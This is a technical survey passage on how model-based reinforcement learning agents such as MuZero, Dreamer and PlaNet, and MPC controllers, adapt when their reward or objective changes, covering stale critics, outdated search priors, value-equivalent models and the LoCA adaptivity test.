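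Recent designs make the reward easier to replace. *InDRiVE* (2025) trains a world model for driving without any task reward, then adds a reward head and can train a task policy on imagined trajectories. The task policy starts as a copy of the exploration policy, so it begins with some behavior learned for exploration.

Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), fits its reward head and policy to a dataset with task labels. It then adds a value head and improves the policy entirely inside the world model. The task label affects the world model's predictions only through the actions, which keeps the agent's goal separate from the effects of its actions. This makes the world model easier to reuse for a new objective, provided that it is accurate in the states the new policy visits.

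### Rerunning search on stored states

Reanalyse is MuZero's method for updating the training targets of old data. As Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe it, the program revisits stored states and reruns the tree search there with the latest networks, without taking any action in the environment. The purpose is to benefit from better networks while the reward stays the same. A version for a new reward would need an extra step at the beginning:

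1. Replace the stored rewards and retrain the reward prediction.
2. Pick a stored state and run the tree search from it, using the new reward predictions along every branch.
3. Train the policy prior to match the visit counts at the root of the tree, and the value network to match the average value that the search found there.
4. Repeat with the updated networks, because the first searches still rely on stale values and a stale policy prior.

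Step 3 uses a different value target from the original MuZero paper, in which Schrittwieser and colleagues add five stored rewards to the network's value for the state that follows them. If the agent collects no new data, the MuZero target uses only states from the recorded trajectories. The value network then learns what the old behaviour would earn under the new reward, so the result is again V_old + G_old.

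In the fork example with a penalty on the old route, if every stored trajectory took that route, the five-step return from the fork is 10 − 5 = 5, although the detour's return is 8. The search may find the detour, but this affects the value network's training only if the target includes the search's value.

Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that multi-step returns can bias the value when the policy has moved away from the behaviour in the data. In their experiments, the benefit of using real rewards seemed to outweigh this harm. But the recorded behaviour and the new policy in those experiments were both based on the same reward, and they would differ much more if the objective were reversed.

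To avoid overfitting, the original method gives errors in the value a quarter of the weight of errors in the policy or the reward. This setting might also slow the correction after a change of reward, when the value network is one of the parts that most needs to change.

The method works well without any interaction with the environment when the reward is unchanged. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on recordings of another agent playing 46 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. The trained agent matched or beat the recorded one in 44 games. Its median score was 265 per cent on the benchmark's scale, compared with 54 per cent for a MuZero network that only imitated the recorded actions.

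However, more searching did not fully make up for less data. In a separate test on 57 games, the researchers cut the frames from 200 million to 20 million while holding total computation constant, and the median score fell from 1,006 per cent of human performance to 127 per cent.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained MuZero with Reanalyse on 45 robot-arm tasks and then measured how well it adapted to tasks with different reward functions. Planning and extra training on predicting observations had clearly helped in new video game levels, but they helped less with the new robot-arm tasks. Evidently, a good method for refreshing targets doesn't remove the need for relevant experience.

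### Missing rewards and missing states

Relabeling is impossible if the new reward depends on something the agent never recorded. For example, a user who wants a quieter robot cannot compute the noise of past steps from camera images alone. A reward predictor trained on new recordings might estimate the noise from motor speeds, if the buffer contains them. The buffer should also keep raw observations, since latent states may lack the relevant detail.

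States the old agent never visited cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the corridor agent always started in the middle and left by exit 1, so the buffer contains nothing from the half near exit 2. The program relabels the data, then starts from the old critic and backs up the recorded squares, using a model to consider every move. The first unvisited square keeps its old value of 2.78, while the value of leaving by exit 1 drops to 1. An agent with one step of lookahead then walks to that unvisited square and stays there, earning nothing, because the neighbouring squares look worse.

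A fresh critic that starts at zero avoids this trap and leads the agent out through exit 1. But it never learns about exit 2, so the agent earns 0.72 when it could earn 1.43. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that a reward predictor similarly cannot learn the reward for an action that never appears in the data, which limits how much the policy can improve.

In *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023), Feng, Hansen and colleagues combine two safeguards with a small amount of new data. They compute value targets only from recorded actions, and they lower a plan's score where several critics disagree. A new trial then corrects overestimates, because the robot tries the overrated action and observes the result. In the corridor, one real visit to the trap would start to reduce its value.

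In one experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up an object among unfamiliar distractors, and its success rate rose from 22 to 67 per cent in 20 trials. When the object was an unfamiliar colour, the success rate stayed at zero. Both changes affected what the camera saw but not the reward, so these results give only a rough idea of how much data a new objective might require. TD-MPC2's 20,000 steps of finetuning for each new task are a closer guide, but that finetuning retrained the whole agent, not just its critic.

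### Values prepared for many objectives

A user who expects the objective to change can do the learning in advance, by training a goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) on many settings of the objective's parameters g. *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control* works this out for a simulated robot that balances on two wheeled legs. Besides 20 measurements of the robot's posture and motion, its value function receives:

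- a target speed between 0 and 1 metre per second;
- a target turning rate between −1.2 and 1.2 radians per second;
- on sloping ground, the slope angle, between −25 and 25 degrees.

The slope angle describes the environment and doesn't appear in the cost, so the same network covers changes in both the objective and the terrain.

Each training episode has a random target. The planner controls the robot with the current value function and stores the states the robot passes through. At regular intervals, the program picks stored states, finds the best H-step plan from each, and trains the value function to match the plan's score, which includes the terminal value. This is the H-step backup from the sweep calculation, applied to a sample of states. Training took 150 episodes of at most 10 seconds each, for a total of at most 25 minutes of simulated time.

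With a control step of 10 milliseconds, the results were:

| Ground | Without a learned value | With the learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Falls at H = 40 and 50, works at 60 and 70 | H = 40 performs about as well as H = 70 without |
| Sloping | Falls at H = 50 and 60, works at 70 and 80 | H = 46 performs about as well as H = 80 without |

The learned value made real-time control possible by allowing a shorter planning horizon. In a test with 15-degree slopes, a planner without a learned value fell when it planned 0.4 seconds ahead. At 0.6 seconds it stayed up, but it couldn't finish its calculations within the 10-millisecond control cycle. With the learned value, the planner stayed up at 0.4 seconds and finished its calculations in time.

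Whether the robot fell depended on what its training covered. It fell in 6 of 10 trials after training on smooth slopes, typically where the slope changed, and in none of 10 after training on bumpy ground.

The target speed and turning rate changed along the figure-of-eight path, and the same value function worked throughout. But it still needed support from planning. When a 40-newton push spun the robot round, the robot recovered with a 0.4-second planning horizon, although the training had not included this manoeuvre. It fell when the planner used the same value function with a 0.24-second horizon.

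A prepared value function covers only the changes its designers anticipated. This one has no input for an energy penalty, so adding one would make it stale like any other critic. More inputs would cover more objectives, but the network would have to learn values for many more combinations. Training also holds each target constant, so the terminal value assumes that the last target in the plan will not change.

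### Recomputed terminal costs in control engineering

Control engineers faced a form of this problem before learned critics were common. Their planners often use a terminal cost and a terminal set, a region around the target where every plan must end. Limon, Alvarado and colleagues note in *MPC for tracking of piece-wise constant references for constrained linear systems* that engineers must redesign such a controller to guarantee stability when the target changes.

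Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*, set out the standard case, a linear system with squared penalties. Each step costs

‖x − x_r‖²_Q + ‖u − u_r‖²_R

Here x is the state, u is the control input, x_r and u_r are their target values, and the matrices Q and R weight the errors. The terminal cost after N steps is ‖x_N − x_r‖²_P. The matrix P depends on the dynamics, Q and R, but not on the target, so when the target changes, only x_r changes in the terminal cost. The engineers still have to recompute the terminal set, which can take a lot of computation, and the planner may find no permitted plan that ends in that set.

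Changing the weights makes P itself stale. Suppose the state is a single number, the control input adds to it directly, and Q = 1. Without other limits, the correct P solves P² = P + R, which gives 1.62 for R = 1. If the user raises the control weight R from 1 to 10, the correct P rises to 3.70, so the old terminal cost is less than half the correct one. In this simple system, solving that equation gives the new P without any relearning.

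Krupa and colleagues describe a planner that doesn't have to recompute anything when the target moves. It chooses a temporary target along with its actions and measures the step costs and the terminal cost from that temporary target. It also adds a penalty for the distance between the temporary target and the real one, which is the only term that changes when the real target does.

If the model is exact and a permitted plan existed before the change, one still exists afterwards, whatever the new target. The system then settles at the target or, if the target is unreachable, at the reachable point with the lowest penalty. However, the planner has more variables to optimise, and it may approach the target less efficiently unless the penalty is steep enough.

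A factory's most profitable operating point can also move. In *Economic MPC for a Changing Economic Criterion for Linear Systems*, Ferramosca, Limon and Camacho (2014) say that a plant's economic objective often changes because of factors such as prices, costs and production demand. They warn that such a change can leave the planner without a permitted plan or make the plant unstable. They choose the terminal parts of their planner so that a permitted plan exists under any economic objective.

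*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) describes related planners that apply the current prices to every simulated step and use a temporary operating point. A constraint prevents the cost at that point from getting worse from one plan to the next. These methods avoid a stale terminal cost because they build it around an operating point that the planner chooses again for each plan. They suit plants that can operate steadily at one setting, but a robot that has to keep running has no such setting.

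## The case that the model and the policy prior are outdated too

Relearning the value corrects only the last term of a plan's score. A policy prior from the old task may still keep the needed actions out of the search, and a model trained on the old agent's experience may still simulate the steps before that term badly wherever that agent rarely went. If the agent relearns its value inside such a model, the model's errors will also affect the new value.

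Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. A user can weaken the prior so that the planner tries more actions, but the extra actions are usually the ones whose results the model predicts least well.

### How long a search can overlook an action

In full, the sum of value and bonus that Schrittwieser and colleagues use to choose each action in MuZero's search is

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

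N(s) is the number of earlier simulations that chose an action in state s, and N(s, a) is how many of them chose a. P(s, a) is the prior's probability for a. Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found after a, rescaled so that the lowest and highest values in the tree become 0 and 1. An untried action starts with Q = 0. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N(s).

As an illustration, suppose training on the old task has left one action with a prior of 0.95 and a rescaled value of 0.3. The new task needs a different action, whose prior is 0.01. With c fixed at 1.25, and ignoring any other actions, the search keeps choosing the favoured action until

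1.25 × 0.01 × √N > 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.95 × √N / (1 + N)

This first holds at N = 754, or at N = 722 if c grows with N as in the published formula. MuZero uses 50 simulations per move in Atari games, so the search would never try the needed action there. It uses 800 in board games, where the search would try the action only near the end.

The wait depends strongly on the prior. With c fixed, an action with a prior of 0.05 gets its first visit after 54 simulations, and one with a prior of 0.001 after about 59,500. Very low priors are likely for actions the old agent never took. Schrittwieser and colleagues don't block illegal moves inside the tree, because the network quickly learns not to predict actions absent from its training data.

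Even a perfect value function doesn't solve this. Suppose the favoured action is now worthless, and the corrected value function lowers its rescaled value from 0.3 to 0. The search still runs about 95 simulations before it tries the needed action, because the favoured action's bonus starts out 95 times as large.

A late discovery also has little effect on which move is played. Suppose the needed action then has the highest value in the tree, and every later simulation chooses it. After 800 simulations it has 46 visits and the favoured action has 754. Since MuZero samples its move in proportion to visits, it plays the needed action about 6 per cent of the time. The needed action would have more visits than the favoured one only after 1,509 simulations.

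If the new task needs two unlikely actions in a row, the planner tries the second only after another 754 visits at the next branching point.

### Why the search stays close to the prior

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain this behaviour more generally. Let y(a) be the share of visits that action a receives. They show that the search approximately maximises

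Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P, y)

The first term is the average value of the chosen actions. KL(P, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the visit shares y are from the prior P. It is large when the search gives few visits to an action with high prior probability. The weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so going from 50 simulations to 800 reduces λ only about fourfold.

The penalty alone would not rule out the needed action. The exact solution is y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example above, once the search has found that the needed action's value is 1, the exact solution after 800 simulations gives that action about 94 per cent of the probability, while the actual visit counts give it 6 per cent. Most of the harm therefore comes from the long wait for a first visit and the slow build-up of visits afterwards.

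Grill and colleagues identify both weaknesses and propose using the exact solution to choose moves and to guide the search. Their version reliably outperformed the original, especially with few simulations. It would favour the needed action as soon as the search discovered that the action was good, but the search would still have to discover this. Before the first visit, the action has a value of 0, and after 50 simulations the exact solution gives it a probability of less than half a per cent.

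### Outdated networks in a changed maze

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, tested a search with an outdated prior and value network but an exact model. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, uses much the same search but with a simulator instead of a learned model. Tamassia and Böhmer trained it in an 8 × 8 maze with two walls, each with one opening, and then moved the openings. The reward stayed the same, 1 for reaching the goal.

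When both openings had swapped sides, AlphaZero did not improve even with a relatively large number of simulations. Removing the prior helped in some mazes where only one opening had moved, but AlphaZero still performed far worse than the researchers' own method.

Much of the problem came from the old value network, which still gave high values to squares next to the old opening, so the search kept simulating moves into the wall. Each bump lowered the estimate only through discounting, much as the corridor agent's estimate fell while it waited beside exit 1.

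Tamassia and Böhmer's method removes the exploration bonus, which also removes the prior's influence on the selection formula. It reuses the previous search tree and cuts off any branch that returns to a state already on its path. The method solved every maze, even with few simulations and without retraining either network. Without the cutoff for repeated states, performance in the swapped mazes fell to nearly zero at any number of simulations.

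The same rule would help in the corridor with two exits. A plan of 23 steps that never revisits a square has to leave the corridor, so a horizon of 23 would be enough, compared with 34 without the rule.

A better search can therefore make up for outdated networks in some cases. But these mazes were small, with four actions and an exact model. In a larger task, a planner without a prior can't search far ahead because there are too many branches.

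A milder remedy is to add noise to the prior, as AlphaZero does during training to encourage exploration. In Tamassia and Böhmer's training setup, noise makes up 40 per cent of the prior at the root of the tree. With four actions, this would raise the needed action's prior from 0.01 to about 0.11 on average, and the search would try it after about 15 simulations instead of 754. However, the noise applies only at the root, so the search would still be slow to try an unlikely action needed later in the plan.

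### Priors in sampling planners

A sampling planner such as TD-MPC's depends less on its prior, because most of its candidates don't come from it. The planner can try actions the prior would never suggest, and it scores simulated actions without a bonus for the ones the prior favours. This protection depends on the planner's design. MBOP, for example, builds all its candidates around a cloned prior.

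Random candidates become less useful as the task gets harder to solve by chance. Suppose a robot has six motors and the new task needs each of them to push in a particular direction. About 1 in 64 random first actions does this, so about 8 of 512 candidates would start correctly. If all six motors must push the right way for five steps in a row, only about 1 in a billion random sequences works. The planner can still find such a sequence by refitting the Gaussian to its best candidates, but only if partly correct sequences score better than the rest.

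### What a value-equivalent model guarantees

Whichever way a planner finds its candidates, it relies on the model to predict their results. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should learn only what planning requires. They define this using the Bellman update of a policy π,

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

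where π chooses the action a, the model predicts the next state s′, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A model that is value equivalent to the environment is as good as the real dynamics for planning with those policies and functions, even if its predicted states are wrong.

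A change of objective can make a harmless error of this kind serious. Suppose pressing a button takes a robot into room A, and rooms A and B both have an old value of 5. A model that wrongly predicts room B still gives the correct update, r + 5γ. Under the new objective, room A is worth 10 and room B is worth 0, so the same model undervalues pressing the button by 10γ. The error therefore affects the update only after the user has corrected the stale values.

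Grimm and colleagues prove that the equivalence extends to weighted sums of the functions in the set, so it still covers some new objectives. If the new reward predictor is accurate, a model that was right for the old value is also right for that value multiplied by a constant, as after a change of units. The guarantee does not cover values outside those weighted sums.

They also calculate how much of the model the requirement leaves undetermined. With 100 states and 4 actions, a table of transition probabilities contains 39,600 free numbers. Requiring correct updates for ten independent functions, under policies that together cover every action, can still leave as many as about 36,000 of them undetermined. Adding policies and functions narrows the choice of models further. If the sets include all possible policies and functions, only the true environment remains, so no other model has a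 guarantee for every objective.

### Features the old reward never needed

A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give the correct value function for each policy in the set. If the set includes every deterministic policy, planning with such a model finds the best policy, even if the model ignores much of the environment. If even one is missing, the guarantee can fail, because the missing policy may be the only optimal one.

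The paper also proves that the model can assign arbitrary dynamics to any feature that doesn't affect these values. This is an advantage while the reward stays the same, because the model doesn't waste capacity on features such as the background of an image. But the values in the definition come from the old reward, so the model may have ignored a feature that is essential under the new one.

Suppose a robot has learned to carry a cup across a room and receives a reward only for arriving. Spilling water does not affect the old values, so the model may use the same hidden state for a full cup and an empty one. If the user then adds a penalty for spilling, a reward predictor that takes this hidden state as input will give the same prediction for both cups. With equal numbers of full and empty cups, the best prediction is the average penalty. More labels will not help unless the user also retrains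 the part of the model that produces the hidden state.

Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A small loss therefore means the model is nearly correct for the policies it was trained on. MuZero trains on data from its own past policies, and there are far fewer of these than there are deterministic policies.

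### What MuZero's model learned in practice

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how far this accuracy extends by comparing the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave. The study trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

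- **The agent's own behaviour.** The predictions were highly accurate over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily with the horizon. The longest horizons were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths the models had simulated in training.
- **Unlikely behaviour.** The researchers tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. In all three, the prediction error rose as the agent's probability of choosing the sequence fell. The trend seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less random.
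- **Later policies.** Models were most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when predicting the results of later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few to show a difference.

He et al. then tested how well the models supported planning. They replaced the value network with random simulated play from the end of each branch, and compared search guided by MuZero's prior with search that gave every action the same prior. Without the learned prior or the value network, search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

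Planning with the learned prior improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander when the search had enough simulations, but by much less than planning with the true model did. In Breakout, it did not beat the prior.

In a separate Cart Pole measurement, the prior kept the search closer to familiar actions, and the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller than with a uniform prior. This suggests that the prior not only saved computation but also steered the search away from the model's worst predictions. A user who removes an outdated prior loses that protection.

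The reward never changed in these experiments, so they support this view only indirectly. They show that the model was unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour, which a new objective often requires. But the researchers measured the model's errors on the old rewards, and it could be more or less accurate on new ones. Their planner also had no value network, whereas a user who changes the objective could keep the old value network or train a new one. And in Breakout, removing the prior did not lower performance more with the learned model than with the true one, so an inaccurate model may not be the main reason for the failure there.

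### Whether planning helps MuZero generalise

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Go on a small board, the puzzle game Sokoban and simulated robots. It compared agents that used MuZero's search for different purposes, and reported their median scores across the tasks on a scale where 0 is a randomly initialised policy and 100 is the full MuZero agent.

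| Use of search | Score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead in training, none when tested | 46.7 |
| Full search to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Full search to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both uses during training | 90.3 |
| Both, and search when tested | 100 |

Search during the final test therefore added less than 10 points, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. After a user replaces the reward without retraining, only search at decision time can change the agent's behaviour. But these figures may understate what search can do, because a policy already good at the old task leaves little to improve.

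Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man, and tested them on new mazes. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores dropped sharply. With the true simulator, the gains were larger, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what direct training on the new mazes would give. Even with the simulator, scores started to fall at 3,125 simulations, which the researchers attribute to errors in the value function and the prior.

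Another test replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations let the planner try each action once and pick the one with the highest value, but this did substantially worse than following the prior alone. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function makes its largest errors after actions the policy rarely takes. They expect the same problem when rewards are sparse and a sampling planner relies on a value function without a prior.

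If a user keeps the old value function and removes only the policy prior, the planner may do worse, because it is more likely to reach states the value function was never trained on. The reward was unchanged here too. If the reward changed, the old value function's errors would add to this problem.

### Models trained without the reward

One could reply that these problems are specific to models like MuZero's. A model that learns to predict images, or general features of images, has no old reward in its training objective, so it should represent the water in the cup even if no past task needed it.

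Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test of this reply in *AnyGoal*. They trained world models on expert recordings of four tasks, then gave the planner new goals in the same environments. One original task, for example, was to push a T-shaped block into position, and one new goal was to move around without touching it. Each position and action in the new tasks was familiar on its own, but many of the combinations were rare in the recordings.

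The five main models learned from images and actions without predicting rewards. Three predicted features of future images, and two generated the images or compressed versions of them. All the planners used the same sampling method. Both groups did worse on new goals, so removing the reward from the training objective was not enough to prevent this.

To find out how much of the problem came from interpreting images, the researchers trained other models directly on the true positions of the objects. When the new task required only free movement, these models planned at least as well as on the original task. When it required contact with objects, they planned consistently worse, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The image-based models lost more performance than these did.

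Nam and colleagues trace part of the problem to the expert's behaviour in the data. The expert nearly always moved towards the block when it was far away. A model can predict such recordings well by learning what the expert usually does next, while largely ignoring the action it receives as input. When the researchers tested this by changing the action and keeping the state fixed, the predictions changed less in regions where the goal had strongly constrained the expert's behaviour. They caution that a smaller change does not necessarily mean a wrong prediction.

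This is better evidence for an outdated model than the MuZero experiments, because the goals actually changed and the planners had no old critic or prior that could have caused the result. However, the planner executed all 25 steps of each plan before replanning, so model errors had more time to build up than they would in a planner that replans at every step.

The paper also describes when a model should predict accurately for combinations of values that it wasn't trained on. If the next value of each variable depends on only a few others, the training data only need to cover the combinations within each of those small groups. A robot that has moved through every part of a room can predict its movement wherever a distant block is, but once it touches the block, its movement depends on more variables. A user whose new objective avoids contact therefore has more reason to trust the old model.

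Keeping more information about the environment doesn't guarantee that a new value function will be easy to learn from it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues, about neural networks in general, that features learned without a value signal are typically poor for estimating values, and that training the model and value together may help an agent adapt. Rajeswar and colleagues did train useful critics after learning a world model without task rewards, which counts against the strongest form of this argument, but they also finetuned the model on the new task.

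The symbolic model from Tamassia and colleagues learns to reconstruct observations separately from predicting rewards. It can therefore keep details that the first reward did not use, but a new reward can still depend only on the symbols.

Training on many objectives may also help. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a method for recovering a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to reach more distant goals. An agent that can pursue many different goals has therefore probably learned more about the environment than one trained for a single reward, and its policy is less likely to exclude the actions a new goal requires.

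Older experiments with MuZero give the reply only limited support. Hamrick and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing observations, which made the model slightly more accurate but did not change the overall pattern of their results. Anand and colleagues tried similar training, which helped less with new rewards than with new game levels.

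## How MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer cope when a reward changes

In principle, an agent with a model should adapt quickly to a new reward. Its model already predicts the effects of its actions, so it only has to learn the reward and plan again. A model-free agent, which learns values or a policy directly from experience, has to revisit the affected states and relearn what to do in each. Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), the test behind the corridor example, checks whether model-based agents have this advantage in practice.

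### The LoCA test

Van Seijen and colleagues modelled the test on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and animals. As in the corridor, there are two exits far apart, but here a one-way boundary surrounds exit 1, so an agent that crosses it can only leave through that exit. The test has three phases:

1. Training on the old task. The agent starts from points all over the environment and trains until its learning has settled.
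2. Local training. The reward at exit 1 drops from 4 to 1, below the 2 that exit 2 still gives, but nobody tells the agent. Every episode now starts inside the one-way zone, so the agent experiences the lower reward many times and sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. Full retraining. The agent again trains from points all over the environment, with the new reward. At regular intervals, the researchers pause its learning, place it roughly halfway between the exits and record whether it reaches exit 2 in time.

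An ideal planner passes from the start of full retraining, because it can combine the new reward with what it already knew about the way to exit 2. The LoCA regret measures how far an agent falls short of this:

regret = Σ_i (1 − f_i) × Δ

Here f_i is the share of episodes in evaluation i that end at exit 2, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that fails every episode for 5,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 5,000. The regrets below are in thousands.

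### When a model helps

In a small grid world, an agent that learned a model and recomputed the value of every square at each step had a regret of exactly 0. Its regret was still 0 when its learning rate was cut to a tenth, or when irrelevant information made the number of states five times as large.

Another agent learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of the square it was on. Its regret was 1.72, rising to 15.67 when irrelevant information increased the number of states tenfold. Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, had a regret of 14.92 without any irrelevant information. A model therefore helps an agent adapt only if the agent also uses it to update the values of places it is not visiting.

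The kind of model matters too. Van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict the result of an action one, two or five steps later. The agent chooses only the first action, and the models predict what happens if it then behaves as usual.

| Steps predicted | Regret without pretraining | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| 5 | 34.51 | 34.77 |

Predicting more steps made learning from scratch faster, but it removed nearly all the benefit of the earlier training. Suppose an agent that used to head for exit 1 considers one step towards exit 2. Both models predict what happens if the agent takes that step and then follows its old policy. The two-step model therefore predicts that the agent will return to where it started, and the five-step model predicts that it will end up three squares closer to exit 1. Neither model can represent the agent continuing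 to exit 2, even if its reward predictions are correct.

### MuZero on Mountain Car

The researchers then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Exit 1 was at the top of the hill. To use exit 2, the car had to nearly stop at the bottom.

MuZero adapted much better than the model-free method Sarsa(λ), with a best LoCA regret of 2.24 compared with 7.30. This advantage came from reusing earlier learning, and it disappeared when both methods were pretrained on a task with nothing useful to transfer. The same MuZero setting then had a regret of 15.21, and Sarsa(λ) had 12.55. Even with useful pretraining, MuZero needed retraining on a very simple task where an ideal planner would need none.

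The result depended on the amount of noise added to the policy prior at the root of the search tree. The experiments also varied the number of steps for which the model was unrolled during training.

| Noise share at the root | LoCA regret, 3 steps unrolled | LoCA regret, 5 steps unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.93 | 6.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 2.46 |
| 0.4 | 4.35 | 4.66 |

With a noise share of 0.6 or more, MuZero no longer learned the correct policy. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations per step made little difference. These results fit the idea that an outdated prior keeps the search away from the needed actions, since noise helps the search reach them and 50 extra simulations may not. But noise also makes the training data more varied, so the improvement could instead have come from a better model.

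Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that parts of MuZero depend too closely on its past behaviour, as the five-step model did, but they did not isolate the cause. Their suspicion is consistent with a later finding by He and colleagues that MuZero's model is less accurate for unlikely actions.

The researchers also tried PlaNet, an agent that learns a model from images and chooses actions with a sampling planner. It would have been an informative comparison because it has no value function or policy prior, but it never learned the original task, so the test could not measure how well it adapted. The researchers think this was most likely because reaching an exit took 80 to 120 steps, far more than in the sparse-reward tasks PlaNet had solved before. Planning without a terminal value works poorly when the reward is that distant.

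### A stricter version of the test

With full retraining, any learner can adapt to a new reward, whether or not it has a model. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, therefore evaluate agents during local training, when they have seen the new reward only from inside the one-way zone. The evaluation episodes start from points throughout the environment. An agent counts as adaptive if its average return is close to the optimum both before and after the change.

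They compared three simple planners in a grid world where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one adapted:

- With a one-step model and value updates at randomly chosen states, the planner reached the optimal policy for the new reward.
- With the same kind of model and updates only at the current state, it did not adapt.
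- With a two-step model and updates at randomly chosen states, it did not adapt either.

The two failed planners mostly moved back and forth and usually earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) did better because it still walked to exit 1 and collected the reduced reward of 1. The corridor calculation had predicted that a partly updated planner would do worse than the old policy alone.

For the planner that updated only its current state, the cause is probably a sharp drop in value at the edge of the one-way zone. Local training lowered the values inside the zone, while the squares just outside kept values based on a reward of 4. The planner would then move towards the zone but avoid entering it.

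Wan and colleagues think a similar problem partly explains MuZero's result on Mountain Car. MuZero stores the value that its search computed at each visited state. When it later trains on that experience, it computes each target by adding a few stored rewards to the stored value of the state that follows, not to a new estimate from the current network. During local training, MuZero doesn't revisit states outside the zone, so the targets for those states still reflect the old reward of 4. The value function remains stale there however long MuZero trains. Rerunning the search on stored states, as Reanalyse does, would refresh these targets.

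### PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher

Wan and colleagues next tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the 2020 version of Dreamer, on Reacher, a task with a much shorter horizon. A simulated two-jointed arm has to move its tip onto a target, and the agent sees only camera images. The researchers placed two targets in opposite corners, with a one-way boundary around the one whose reward would fall. The arm earned a target's reward for every step its tip spent on it.

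Both agents have a large replay buffer, which still contained many examples of the old reward when the change came. The researchers tried two ways of handling it:

- **Keeping the old data.** The model continued to overestimate the reward at target 1, because it trained on a mixture of old and new examples. The agents did not adapt during local training and still did poorly in full retraining. DreamerV2 failed to switch to the better target even after much longer retraining.
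- **Clearing the buffer.** The researchers deleted the old data and refilled the buffer with 50 episodes of random actions. The model then learned the new reward at target 1 correctly, but its reward predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. With no old examples to practise on, the network had overwritten what it knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* and found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at target 1. The true reward there was now 1, and the other target gave 2. Even a perfect planner would choose the wrong target with these predictions.

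New data corrects such an error slowly. If a fraction p of the stored examples at target 1 contain the new reward, a network trained to minimise squared error predicts their average, 4 − 3p. This falls below 2 only when more than two thirds of the examples are new. Until then, more training on the same mixture does not help.

PlaNet failed because its reward predictions were wrong. It has no value function that could go stale, and its planning horizon of 50 steps was long enough for it to do well on the original task. DreamerV2 does have a critic, but it trains that critic on imagined rewards, so wrong reward predictions also produce wrong values. These results are therefore evidence about how agents learn a changed reward from experience, not direct evidence about planners that combine a correct new reward with an old value function.

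### An agent that adapted

Wan and colleagues found one method that did adapt on Mountain Car, a variant of Dyna. Dyna agents use a learned model to update the values of states they are not currently visiting. This variant represents each state by a small set of active features from overlapping grids and uses linear functions instead of neural networks. Learning about one region therefore has little effect on predictions elsewhere, which largely avoids catastrophic forgetting.

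An earlier linear Dyna algorithm failed the same test. It planned from artificial feature patterns that did not correspond to real states. The new version planned from stored real states, and this small change brought its return close to the optimum after local training. It also worked when 30 or 50 per cent of the car's actions had random effects.

The best version stored up to 4 million states, as many as the agent visited in the whole experiment. With a much smaller store, states from the one-way zone soon replaced all the others, and the agent stopped updating values elsewhere. The large store caused no interference because the agent used it only to choose where to plan and took the rewards from its current model.

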